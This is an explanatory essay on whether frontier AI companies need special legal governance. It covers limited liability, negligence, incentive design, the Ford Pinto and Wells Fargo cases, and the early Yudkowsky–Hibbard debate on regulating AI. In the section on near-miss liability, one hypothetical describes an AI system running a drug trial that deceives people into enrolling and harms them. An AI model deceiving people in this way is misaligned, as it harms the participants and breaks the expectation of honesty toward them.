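# Whether companies building advanced AI need special governance, and how left and right divide on it

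## What special governance of a company means

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Lawyers call such companies frontier developers, though each law sets its own threshold. People disagree about what should control these companies' conduct. Some trust the conscience and training of employees, some the rules a company writes for itself, and some the law that already binds every business. Others want special governance, meaning duties that the state places on a class of companies because of what they build. Banks, drug makers and operators of nuclear plants already have such duties. Whether AI developers should have them too depends partly on the technology, but also on what a company is, what it stands to lose when it does harm, and some political disagreements much older than AI.

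### The company as a legal person

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners and workers. It owns property, signs contracts and faces lawsuits in its own name, and it continues to exist when its founders leave. Its owners, the shareholders, have limited liability, which means that if the company cannot pay what it owes, they can lose only what they paid for their shares. Someone who bought $1,000 of shares in a company that then collapses under $5 billion of court judgments loses $1,000.

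Society invented limited liability and can change its terms, as Strine (2025) stresses in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*. Leo Strine was chief justice of Delaware, whose law governs many of the largest American companies. He rejects the textbook view that shareholders profit only after the company has met every other claim. He argues that companies pay out profits all the time, and that investors often get back more than they put in from firms that never pay for the damage their products did. The usual defence of limited liability is that fewer people would fund new ventures if everything they owned were at risk. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal identities for AI agents, describes it as a kind of subsidy to entrepreneurship, and adds that courts still have several doctrines for holding owners liable when their company causes harm.

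Shareholders elect a board of directors to run the company, and the board hires and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors owe the company a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means not using their position for their own gain. Delaware courts leave honest, informed business decisions alone, even bad ones, but a director may not knowingly have the company break the law because it would be profitable. A legal duty on the company therefore binds its directors more strongly than a moral duty does.

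Shareholders who dislike the results can vote the board out, though this threat is weak where a founder holds shares with extra votes. Strine argues that large investment institutions use their power to press managers for immediate returns, with the threat of replacing them if they don't deliver. He compares the outcome to a badly refereed football match in which even the cleanest players are fouling by the second half. Some AI developers have tried to reduce this pressure by becoming public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

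### Ordinary law, and what special governance would add

An AI developer is subject to many general laws even where no legislature has passed a law about AI. Contract law requires it to keep its contractual promises to customers. Fraud law punishes lies to customers and investors, consumer protection law bans unfair and deceptive practices, and competition law forbids fixing prices with rivals or monopolising a market by improper means.

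The main instrument for dealing with physical harm is negligence, the part of tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful injury) that makes careless people pay for the damage they cause. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explained in Lawfare in May 2024 that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, whether or not they are customers. A developer that carelessly builds, stores or releases a system may have to pay for the resulting injuries and property damage. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that tort liability applies unless a statute removes it, and that no American statute removes it for software in general.

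The reach of this law is less certain. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. No state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product; if it is, developers would face the stricter rules that apply to manufacturers. Negligence law also compensates purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, so a consumer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against the developer. Courts have only begun to hear such suits. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. By January 2026, Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle it and four related cases, so none of them reached a verdict.

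Ordinary governance rules apply to a bakery as much as to OpenAI. Special governance would add duties for AI companies, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release or letting outsiders inspect their safety practices. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act are early examples. Both require frontier developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

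*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in the American states in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Many of the bills regulate a use of AI rather than the companies that build it. For example, nearly all states forbid sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent, and such a law applies to whoever makes or spreads the image, whatever company built the tool.

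Special governance mostly applies before harm occurs and ordinary law mostly afterward, but there are exceptions. Strine would begin by making companies strictly liable for harm their AI causes, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. If that rule applied only to AI developers, it would be special governance, even though it would take effect only after someone had been hurt.

### When a company can lose less than it risks

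The economic case for going beyond ordinary law begins with externalities, the costs of a company's decisions that fall on people outside it and so do not appear in its accounts. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, note that when a factory pollutes a river, the government can tax the pollution. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats the risk from frontier AI as the same kind of problem but doubts that a tax would work, because nobody can measure a developer's contribution to the risk the way they can measure tons of carbon. He prefers to make developers pay for harm when it occurs.

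An invented example shows where that runs into trouble. Suppose that releasing a model would gain a company $2 billion and carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the size, is $10 billion, five times the gain. But the company has assets of $100 billion, and once those are gone it has nothing left to pay with. Its expected loss is

chance of harm × the smaller of (harm, assets) = 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion.

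Releasing the model earns the company $1 billion on average but leaves society as a whole $8 billion worse off, if the model brings no other benefit. This can happen even if no one in the company is careless or dishonest. Limited liability caps what the shareholders can lose, so the victims cannot recover the other $900 billion from them.

The result in this example depends on the numbers chosen. A company with more than $200 billion of assets would not release the model, because its expected loss would exceed the $2 billion gain, although with $200 billion it could pay for only a fifth of the harm. If the gain were $8 billion, only a company with more than $800 billion of assets would be deterred. The calculation also assumes that victims always sue and win in full; if they succeed half the time, the expected loss halves. And it leaves out the benefits to others. If the model were worth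 $9 billion to its users beyond what they paid, releasing it would be good for society on balance, which is why Ramakrishnan and others worry about liability so strict that it suppresses useful models.

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it may do. The economist Steven Shavell argued that such a party will disregard any liability beyond its assets, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies his argument to young companies selling AI legal help. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect.

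Yet Trout also supplies the best evidence that the cap matters less for frontier AI than the example suggests. He asked which developers would go bankrupt if they suddenly owed $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Many startups could not, and it was unclear whether OpenAI could. xAI looked safer because it had Elon Musk's backing, though limited liability means he would not have to pay. Trout says the result surprised him. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and had earlier argued that the industry's main distortion was that companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause. He now thinks the race for market share matters at least as much, and doubts that Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman would behave much differently if the law made their companies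 keep $20 billion in cash.

Trout's figures date from mid-2025, and the startups have grown richer since. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and at $500 billion in a share sale that October. But a valuation reflects expected future profits, and a disaster that leads to lawsuits may also destroy that value. Trout notes that investors might rush to sell.

So whether the cap matters depends on the size of the harm. Friedman (2025) notes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and that one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. The richest developers could perhaps pay for damage on the scale of Katrina, but none could pay for a pandemic. Weil adds that a large enough catastrophe might leave no working courts to award damages. The largest companies have ample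 money to pay for ordinary harms, such as a defective product or a leaked database. For those harms, the weak point of ordinary law is that victims may be unable to prove a claim.

### Four answers

Each answer in the dispute affects a different part of the decision to release the model. Educating individuals affects the people who take part in that decision. An engineer who understands the 1% and has been taught that it is her responsibility may object, refuse or resign even though the release is profitable.

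If the company relies on its own rules, it makes the decision earlier, before the $2 billion is at stake. It adopts a safety framework and promises not to release a model that fails certain tests. This promise is a voluntary commitment, so no court or agency can enforce it merely because the company made it.

Those who would rely on ordinary law want to change a company's incentives by making it pay costs that now fall on others. To get around the cap, Weil would charge companies for near misses. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might deceive people into taking part, causing 100 of them $100,000 of harm each. If a jury found that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, each victim would collect a further $20 million in punitive damages. Courts now generally require malice or recklessness before they award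 such damages, so Weil's plan needs a change in the law. He grants that it fails if catastrophes are likely to come without near misses first. Bryan and Teodoridis also lean towards liability while a technology is uncertain, and would reserve advance restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms.

Special regulation gives the state, or a checker the state recognises, a role in the decision before release. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law at length but still supports special regulation because, he argues, the prospect of lawsuits discourages a developer from looking for the 1% or telling anyone about it. Some proposals combine the two approaches by requiring a developer to buy insurance, which makes the insurer a kind of overseer. Weil also accepts some direct regulation, for instance of security against foreign governments' hackers, so much of the disagreement is over which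 instrument to rely on most.

### Left, right and three separate questions

In American politics, the left broadly wants the state to correct markets and protect workers and consumers from them. The right broadly favours private enterprise and lighter regulation. Libertarians, who usually side with the right on economics, start from individual freedom and property rights and want the state to justify every use of force, including surveillance and policing. The populist right consists of conservatives who distrust large technology companies and accept using state power to restrain them.

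Describing the debate as left against right combines three separate questions. The first is whether competition and reputation will make companies behave well. The second is whether officials will regulate competently and fairly. The third is whether it is dangerous for a few companies to hold great power over information and work, even if they break no law. The table gives typical answers, but individuals often depart from them.

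| | Trust in markets | Trust in the state | Fear of concentrated corporate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Low | Fairly high on economic regulation, lower on surveillance | High |
| Pro-business right | High | Low on economic regulation, higher on defence | Low |
| Libertarian | High | Low throughout | Low, unless state favour created the power |
| Populist right | Mixed | Accepts its power over technology companies, distrusts many of its agencies | High |

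The left and the populist right can therefore back the same bill while agreeing on little besides the last column. A libertarian and a left-wing civil-liberties lawyer can both oppose another bill because they distrust the agency that would administer it.

The answers to these questions can also conflict within a single position. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that measures to decentralise the AI industry may make enforcement harder. The capped loss is also a problem for anyone who would prefer fifty small developers to five giants, because each small developer would hold less power but would also have far less money to pay for any damage it caused.

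## 1970 to 2020: Whether good employees are enough, on the evidence of other industries

Executives, engineers and sales staff in other industries had to choose between profit and other people's safety long before frontier AI models existed. Their record is the best evidence on whether decent, well-trained employees can control what a company does. The modern debate starts from an essay by the economist Milton Friedman, published in the *New York Times* in September 1970.

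Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, held that only people can have responsibilities, so talk of a large company's social responsibility must refer to its executives. Executives work for the owners, and their duty is to run the company as the owners wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". An executive who goes further, for instance by cutting pollution by more than the law requires and the company's interests justify, is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or workers. Friedman called this a tax imposed by someone no voter chose. He also doubted that the executive would spend the money well, since knowing how to make and sell a product does not teach anyone how to stop inflation.

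Friedman thought an executive could follow his conscience by giving away his own income, refusing to work for certain companies, or resigning, and that someone who owns a whole business could run it at a loss for a good cause. Employees who have protested or resigned at AI companies were using a freedom he defended. In his view, though, a hired chief executive who delays a profitable product for the public's sake needs the owners' consent.

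Friedman's essay leaves a good deal to the state, though people often cite it in favour of light regulation. He treated pollution control as a matter for government, and he could not see how a society could do without politics altogether. His doctrine therefore works only as well as the rules within which companies compete. *Milton Friedman 50 years later* (2020), a collection of essays from ProMarket, adds that his 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom* had tied the doctrine to competitive markets, in which no single participant has much power. An industry with a handful of sellers may not meet that condition.

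Friedman also predicted that shareholders would fire an executive who put conscience before profit, and that customers and employees would leave for less scrupulous rivals. He thought this was a minor drawback of a system that also makes it hard for bad people to do harm. Someone who worries about what companies do to outsiders can accept the prediction and draw the opposite conclusion.

The law professor Christopher Stone argued in *Where the Law Ends* (1975) that a company's obligations go beyond obeying the law, because the law was failing to control companies (see Hirschtick's 1976 review, *The Conscience of a Corporation*). A court that fines a large company takes money from its shareholders, while the managers who made the decision usually keep their jobs. If a court holds a manager liable, insurance or the company itself often pays. A fine on the whole firm may barely affect a division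 that has to meet its own profit goal. The division's staff also have reasons to keep bad news from their superiors, whom the courts may then excuse because they did not know. An article on the Cato Institute's website quotes Stone's summary: "The people who call the shots don't bear the risks." This is a problem even when a company is rich enough to pay every claim against it.

Stone wanted to change how companies make decisions. A federal commission would appoint part-time public directors, with their own staff, to the boards of the 262 largest companies. They would check compliance with the law and take calls from whistle-blowers. Stone also wanted legislation to define certain jobs, such as a vice-president for environmental affairs at a heavily polluting company, and to punish holders who neglected them. Companies would have to study the effects of important decisions beforehand and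 train their staff to care about those effects. Hirschtick admired the plan but thought it asked too much of the public directors. Congress never created the commission, so nobody knows how well the directors would have done.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

In the same year as Stone's book, the management scholar Steven Kerr published a short article on why organisations so often get behaviour they say they don't want. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that tried to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims. It counted complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when they were paid too little but kept quiet when they were paid too much, so new staff soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt. An outstanding worker got a 5% raise, an ordinary one 4%, and a grossly negligent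 one 3%. But anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise, so the company got good attendance rather than the good work it hoped for.

Kerr lists other cases that could describe a software company. Managers hope to hear bad news early but reward people who agree with the boss. They hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects. He blames a fondness for simple numbers and the difficulty of seeing some kinds of work, but adds that managers may be getting exactly what they want, whatever they say in public. Kerr accepts that some employees will do good work without reward, but he calls an employer who relies on them "only a fortunate bystander".

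His examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Boettger and Greer replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so a seemingly inconsistent reward system can be sensible. A clinic might pay surgeons for each operation and rely on their professional ethics to prevent needless ones. That works as long as the surgeons' ethics are strong enough to keep them from operating just for the money.

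The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed such conflicts mathematically. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with schoolteachers who receive a bonus for their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well and curiosity hardly at all, so critics of the bonus expected teachers to neglect curiosity. In the model, a worker divides her time between a measured and an unmeasured task. Only the total time matters to her, and she is happy to work up to a certain point without extra pay. Her employer pays

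wage = fixed salary + bonus rate × measured result.

Suppose an employee has two tasks, only one of which her employer can measure, and her work is worthless to the employer if she neglects the other. Any bonus for the measured task will lead her to spend all her time on it, because an hour on the other task is just as tiring and earns no bonus. With no bonus, she does not mind how she divides her time, so she will follow the employer's instructions. The best bonus rate is therefore zero, even if the employer can measure one task very well.

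The result is this stark because the two tasks compete for the same hours. A bonus does less damage if working on one task makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the tasks, so that one employee does the easily measured work for high incentive pay and another does the rest. A safety team on fixed salaries, separate from the people with launch targets, would fit that advice.

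Some evidence comes from fast-food chains. Owners of franchised restaurants paid at most 10% of sales to the chain and kept the rest, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. The theory attributes this difference to ownership, because a franchisee who runs down the restaurant loses part of its future value and a salaried manager does not. Giving employees shares in their company might make them more careful for the same reason, but only about damage that lowers the share price, which an externality may never do.

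### A worker who cares about safety

The worker in that model has no preference between the two tasks. The following illustration, with invented numbers, gives her one. An employee has 40 hours a week to divide between output, which earns a bonus, and safety checks, which nobody measures. She values the checks all the same. The first hour of them is worth $60 to her, and each further hour is worth $2 less than the one before, because she does the most important checks first. She stops when the next hour of checking is worth no more to her than the bonus she would lose, so

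safety hours = (value of the first hour − bonus per hour) ÷ 2.

Training in ethics might raise the value of the first hour to $80. The table shows how she then divides her week.

| Bonus per hour of output | Safety hours before training | Safety hours after training |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30 | 40 |
| $20 | 20 | 30 |
| $40 | 10 | 20 |
| $60 | 0 | 10 |

Training adds ten hours of safety work at every level of bonus, but a $20 increase in the bonus cancels that gain. Competition tends to raise the bonus, because a company that is losing customers to a faster rival has a reason to pay more for speed. If the bonus reaches $80 an hour, even the trained employee stops checking altogether.

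Some engineers will refuse to approve an unsafe product no matter how large the bonus, but the company can give their work to someone else.

Promotion has a similar effect over a longer period. Suppose a department has 50 employees who value the first hour of checking at $60 and 50 who value it at $80, and all of them earn a $40 bonus. The first group spends 30 hours a week on output and the second 20. If the company promotes the ten people with the highest output, all ten will come from the group that cares less about safety, and they will set the next year's targets. This can happen without anyone changing their mind or behaving badly. Training that raised everyone's concern by $20 would not prevent it, because employees would still rank in the same order by output.

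### An idealist at Ford

In 1970, Ford introduced the Pinto, a small car meant to compete with European and Japanese imports. The company had developed it in about 25 months, compared with an industry average of 43, and had required it to cost no more than $2,000 and weigh no more than 2,000 pounds. (Boeing later designed the 737 MAX under similar pressure from a rival.) Work on the factory tools was well under way when tests showed that the fuel tank often broke open in rear-end collisions at about 31 miles an hour. Ford crashed 11 cars, and only three tanks survived, all in cars with some kind of added protection.

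Ford left out one remedy that would have cost $11 a car. This broke no law. Federal regulators had proposed a fuel-tank standard in 1968, but the car industry fought it, and it did not take effect until 1976.

Dennis Gioia joined Ford in the summer of 1972 with degrees in engineering and business. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia 2013, first published in 1992), he recalls that he had demonstrated against the Vietnam War and, in class, attacked the way businesses behaved. When friends asked why he would work for Ford, he said he could change it better from the inside. He was soon competing with other new graduates for recognition, in what he calls a tournament, and he enjoyed it. By the summer of 1973 he was Ford's recall coordinator. He tracked reports of defects and made the first recommendation on whether to recall a car.

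A few reports described Pintos that had burned after slow collisions. One included photographs of a car in which several people had died, and Gioia filed it without marking it as special. Later he saw a burned-out Pinto at a company depot and was so horrified that he brought the case to his department for review. His colleagues wondered why he had raised it. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall, though they had not yet seen the crash tests. When the department learned of the tests, it compared the Pinto with competing small cars and found that they all did badly and the Pinto did slightly worse than the rest, and Gioia again voted against a recall.

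Gioia considers several explanations, including that his principles were shallow, that the company intimidated him, or that it won him over. He prefers the explanation that he did not notice a moral question. He was overseeing about 100 recall campaigns, more than half of them about safety, and had learned to look for either a large number of failures or a clear cause. The Pinto reports showed neither. Psychologists call such a learned routine a script. Gioia's script also left out emotion, because he could not have done the job while dwelling on every possible death.

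The employee in the illustration sees the danger and weighs it against a bonus, but Gioia describes a different failure. By his account, he already cared about safety and did not see that the file called for it, so making him care more might have changed nothing. This is one man's recollection, written long afterwards, and he warns that he may be rewriting history. His account is supported, though, by the fact that he owned a Pinto during this period and sold it to his sister, which he would hardly have done if he had thought it unusually dangerous.

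A Ford memo made the case notorious. It compared the $137 million cost of an $11 repair to 12.5 million cars and trucks with $49.5 million in benefits, mainly from preventing 180 deaths and 180 serious burns. The memo used the federal road-safety regulator's figure of $200,000 per death; at about $690,000, the costs and benefits would have been equal. Gioia presents the calculation as Ford's justification for not changing the fuel tank. The law professor Gary Schwartz disputed this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), arguing that Ford had prepared the memo for the regulator, about fires after rollovers, and had not used it to design the Pinto. The case for calling Ford callous is therefore weaker than the legend suggests, though the tests and the omitted repair still support it.

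Outside pressure eventually made Ford change the car. Ford fitted better protection to the 1977 models because the fuel-tank standard had come into force. Early in 1978 a jury awarded a burned Pinto passenger $125 million in punitive damages, later reduced to $6.6 million. That summer the regulator declared the older cars defective and Ford recalled them. Indiana also prosecuted the company for reckless homicide after three teenage girls died in a Pinto, but a jury acquitted it. The episode supports the case for regulation. It also shows a difficulty in Friedman's position, because Ford had stayed within the rules but its own industry had helped to delay the fuel-tank standard.

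### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, paid its branch staff extra for selling more products to existing customers. Thousands of employees met their targets by opening accounts customers had not requested. Some temporarily moved money from a customer's real account into the new one so that the sale would count towards their pay. The practice lasted at least five years, according to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

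The bank settled with the authorities in September 2016. In its consent order, the CFPB (2016) reported the bank's estimate that staff had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts without clear authorisation between May 2011 and July 2015. About 85,000 of those accounts had cost customers some $2 million in fees, or roughly $24 per account. In a summary of the case, the CFPB (2016) put the total, including credit cards, at more than two million. Customers may have authorised some of these accounts, so the true number of unauthorised accounts could be lower.

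Wells Fargo paid $100 million to the CFPB, $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and $50 million to Los Angeles. It also had to refund customers an expected $2.5 million and hire an independent consultant to review its sales practices, as Banking and Finance Law Daily (2016) reported. The bank dismissed 5,300 employees for taking part, according to *Wells Fargo to pay $185M; 5,300 fired* (2016) by NAFCU, a trade association of credit unions.

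Wells Fargo made those dismissals over about five years, but employees kept opening false accounts. The *New York Times* reported in September 2016 that the bank had also warned staff at ethics seminars not to open accounts without permission, but that many felt they had to meet their targets to keep their jobs. The bank is unlikely to have hired thousands of dishonest people by chance. Regulators faulted the company as well as its staff. The OCC's *Consent Order for a Civil Money Penalty* (2016) cites deficiencies in how the bank managed and oversaw its sales practices.

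Gioia's department broke no rule, but opening accounts in customers' names without permission was plainly illegal and also violated Friedman's doctrine. The bank's owners gained little, since most of the accounts earned no fees. Managers had counted accounts because real accounts bring in business, but staff raised the count without bringing in the business. Within days of the settlement, the bank announced it would drop its product sales goals, which is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom would have advised.

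### Whether ethics training changes conduct

Neither case shows what the same employees would have done with better training. Finding out requires comparing people with similar jobs but different training. *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (2020), by Zachary Kowaleski, Andrew Sutherland and Felix Vetter, makes such a comparison. Many American investment advisers qualify by passing a standard exam. In 2010 the organisation that sets it cut the share of the exam devoted to rules and ethics from about 80% to 50%, replacing it with technical material.

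The researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version, which covered more ethics, were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. Because colleagues at one firm face much the same targets, the difference probably does not come from their pay. The researchers also considered whether the advisers had only learned more rules, or whether the new exam had attracted a different sort of person. They concluded that the older exam had changed what advisers regarded as acceptable.

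This is good evidence that education can work. A reduction of a quarter is substantial for a change in one exam, though three-quarters of the misconduct remains. The advisers also work under detailed rules and can lose their licences, while AI developers have few settled rules and need no licence. An adviser can usually decide by herself not to cheat a client, but an AI researcher seldom decides alone whether to release a model.

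The study also found that advisers who had passed the ethics-heavy exam were more likely to leave employers that had scandals, and that their departures helped predict later scandals. Leaving protects an adviser's conscience and may warn outsiders, but it also removes from the firm some of the people most likely to object, much as promotion does in the illustration above.

Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested a lighter kind of instruction in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make an ethical decision in each of 11 short scenarios. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, and observed no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

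The experiment is limited evidence about education in general, because reading a code just before answering questions is a much weaker treatment than studying for an exam on which a career depends. The decisions were also hypothetical, so no one faced a deadline or stood to lose a bonus, and a study of 168 people could miss a small effect. But the result is still evidence against expecting engineers to behave differently because their company published a code and asked them to read it.

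Gioia had reached the same view of codes from his own experience. He thought they were too general for anyone in a busy office to connect with a particular decision. He recommended role-playing exercises that interrupt a familiar routine at the moment when an ethical question should arise, so that employees learn to stop and think there. He did not test the idea. It would fit both studies, since the advisers had to learn how specific rules applied to their work and the developers were only shown a general code. But the studies differ in too many other ways to show whether he was right.

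### Whether blaming the system excuses people

Talbott (2003), the editor of a newsletter on technology and responsibility, objected to blaming corporations. He argued that a corporation consists of employees and stockholders, and that it has power because the rest of us buy its products. In his view, blaming anyone would make no sense if a corporation ran by itself like a machine, but if people can change it, they share the responsibility for what it does. He also thought it odd to distrust the people who run large organisations but place one's hopes in the government, the largest of all.

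Talbott also denied that managers have a duty to maximise profits. He said the phrase is too vague to guide anyone, because it does not specify over what period or for which shareholders. In his view, a manager's duty is to the company's mission, and profit matters as far as it serves that mission. Friedman would have answered that the owners decide what the mission is, but on either view someone chooses the company's targets.

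The objection has force because individuals did make choices. Senior people set the sales goals at Wells Fargo and the limits on the Pinto's cost and weight at Ford. They had more freedom than the employees below them, and talk of "the system" can hide this. In January 2020 the bank's former chief executive, John Stumpf, accepted a $17.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from banking. Junior employees had choices too. Most of the branch staff kept their jobs, and although some of them may have cheated undetected, probably not all of them did. Gioia defended his votes for years, but he came to believe that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road.

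The objection does not show that the targets can stay as they are. A court can punish a reckless driver while the city redesigns the junction where he crashed. Talbott's faith in consumers is also justified only if they know what they are buying. The first Pinto owners could not have known about the crash tests, because even Ford's recall coordinator had not seen them.

Stone's proposals would have made individuals more accountable by giving specific people legal duties and punishing them for neglect. Ford might have had an officer legally required to send crash-test results to the recall department. Gioia and his colleagues would then have had the results before their first vote, although they voted the same way when they later received them.

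## 2001 to 2012: The first dispute over who would set an AI's values

In the early 2000s, a small group of researchers argued about an AI more intelligent than people, which did not exist yet, and about who would choose its goals. Many of them wrote on SL4, an email list about the singularity, their name for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and transform society.

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. He opposed requiring Friendliness by law and predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to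 solve the safety problem. He thought a committee or Congress would instead enforce whatever sounded most plausible to its members. He expected them to choose unbreakable commands like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, which he thought wrongly treated AI as a rebel to be restrained.

He thought even a correct theory would be hard to enforce. A law could order programmers to write modular code, with cleanly separated parts, but programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and whose requirements a court could check. This is a very demanding test. The fuel-tank standard made Ford change the Pinto even though it did not guarantee that no car would burn.

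Yudkowsky also opposed a review board of eminent scientists. He thought it could help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it would hinder all the others. Such a board could still reduce the overall risk if one project were much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that four projects each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth, careless one has a 50% chance. If all five run their systems, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 52%. A board that doubled the risk at the four careful projects but cut the careless one's to 10% would lower the total to about 17%. If all five projects had been careful, the same board would have raised the total from about 5% to about 10%.

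Yudkowsky hoped the brightest team would finish first, and he thought its AI would probably become powerful enough to control whatever came later, including a careless project's AI. But he warned that more computing power makes an AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely, so a team with enough hardware could eventually succeed without much understanding. If computing power became abundant enough, he wrote, humanity might survive a race among ten leading projects but not among a hundred.

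### The owners of the largest computers

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought Yudkowsky had left out politics. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, agreed that individual researchers would make the breakthroughs and that many of them would want to help everyone. But he argued that they would publish their ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer, or that a government would seize them. The most powerful AIs would run on wealthy organisations' $5 billion computers rather than researchers' $5,000 ones. The owners would therefore choose the AIs' goals, with companies choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could protect everyone else, by pushing elected governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development. He pointed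 out that regulation already restrained powerful organisations from polluting or selling dangerous products.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) gave an example of seizure, recalling George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the US government took over the work and threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised it, but later more or less gave up suppressing such research. The case shows that a state can take control of a discovery, without showing that it can keep others from making the same one.

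His main claim can hold even if researchers are strong-willed and honest. Employees at Wells Fargo worked towards targets that other people had set. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a bonus does most damage when one goal is much easier to measure than another, and an AI company can measure revenue far more easily than safety.

Yudkowsky (2003) answered the next day, under the subject line *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He thought the danger was accident rather than greed. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it fair ones, because designing a fair scheme was the easy part. Without that knowledge, people would build a machine that did something nobody wanted, not even its owner, so those who fought over the AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also admitted that no guidelines he could write would make a project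 safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written them themselves.

This answer shows that a company with the necessary skill could choose fair values, but not that it would. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone with that skill would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit, but this again relies on the character of a few experts. Greed and accident are also harder to separate than he suggested, because a company in a hurry to sell its product can cause accidents it didn't want, as Ford did when its cars burned.

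Readers were still arguing about this in 2012. One claimed that nobody would manage to build an AI that served only an exclusive club, because people would object to the unfairness and support a fairer project. Another told him to replace "AI project" with "company" and see whether the argument still worked.

### A regulation on request

On 26 May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a good outcome more likely if the government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard replied three days later with a draft, warning that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement and that professionals would have to improve it.

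His rule covered any machine that learned, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time, and that could perform at least 10^15 (a million billion) mathematical operations per second. Such a machine had to have "human happiness" as its only initial goal. He based the threshold on experts' guesses and wanted it low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person but high enough to exclude ordinary software. Harmless learning systems above the threshold could get an exemption after an inspection, and courts would settle disputes.

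Hibbard offered two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project could build such machines, much as only the Manhattan Project could build nuclear weapons. Under the milder version, the government would also license outside projects and place inspectors in their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. In both cases, the national academies of science and engineering would oversee the reviews, and treaties would set up international inspections like those for nuclear energy.

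He would also have controlled chips, because anyone can buy one but only a few factories make them. Manufacturers could add a circuit that shut a powerful chip down if someone used it in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. Or the state could ban the open sale of any chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Hibbard opposed a similar circuit that the industry was considering for copyright protection, but he would accept one for this purpose.

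Officials could probably have enforced the hardware rules, because a large computer centre needs a lot of equipment and staff, and Hibbard expected the police to find informers among the staff. The kind of centre he had in mind performed 4 × 10^13 operations per second, and the threshold was 25 times higher.

Hibbard's threshold became outdated because he relied on predictions that chips would stop improving at around 10^12 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 10^15 at the reduced precision common in AI training, so a single one would reach the threshold. A PlayStation 5 games console performs about 10^13, ten times the higher of Hibbard's two limits for chips on open sale. An agency could have raised the limits only if the law allowed it to. A limit on speed also doesn't account for running time, because a computer at half the threshold does as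 much work in two days as one at the threshold does in a day.

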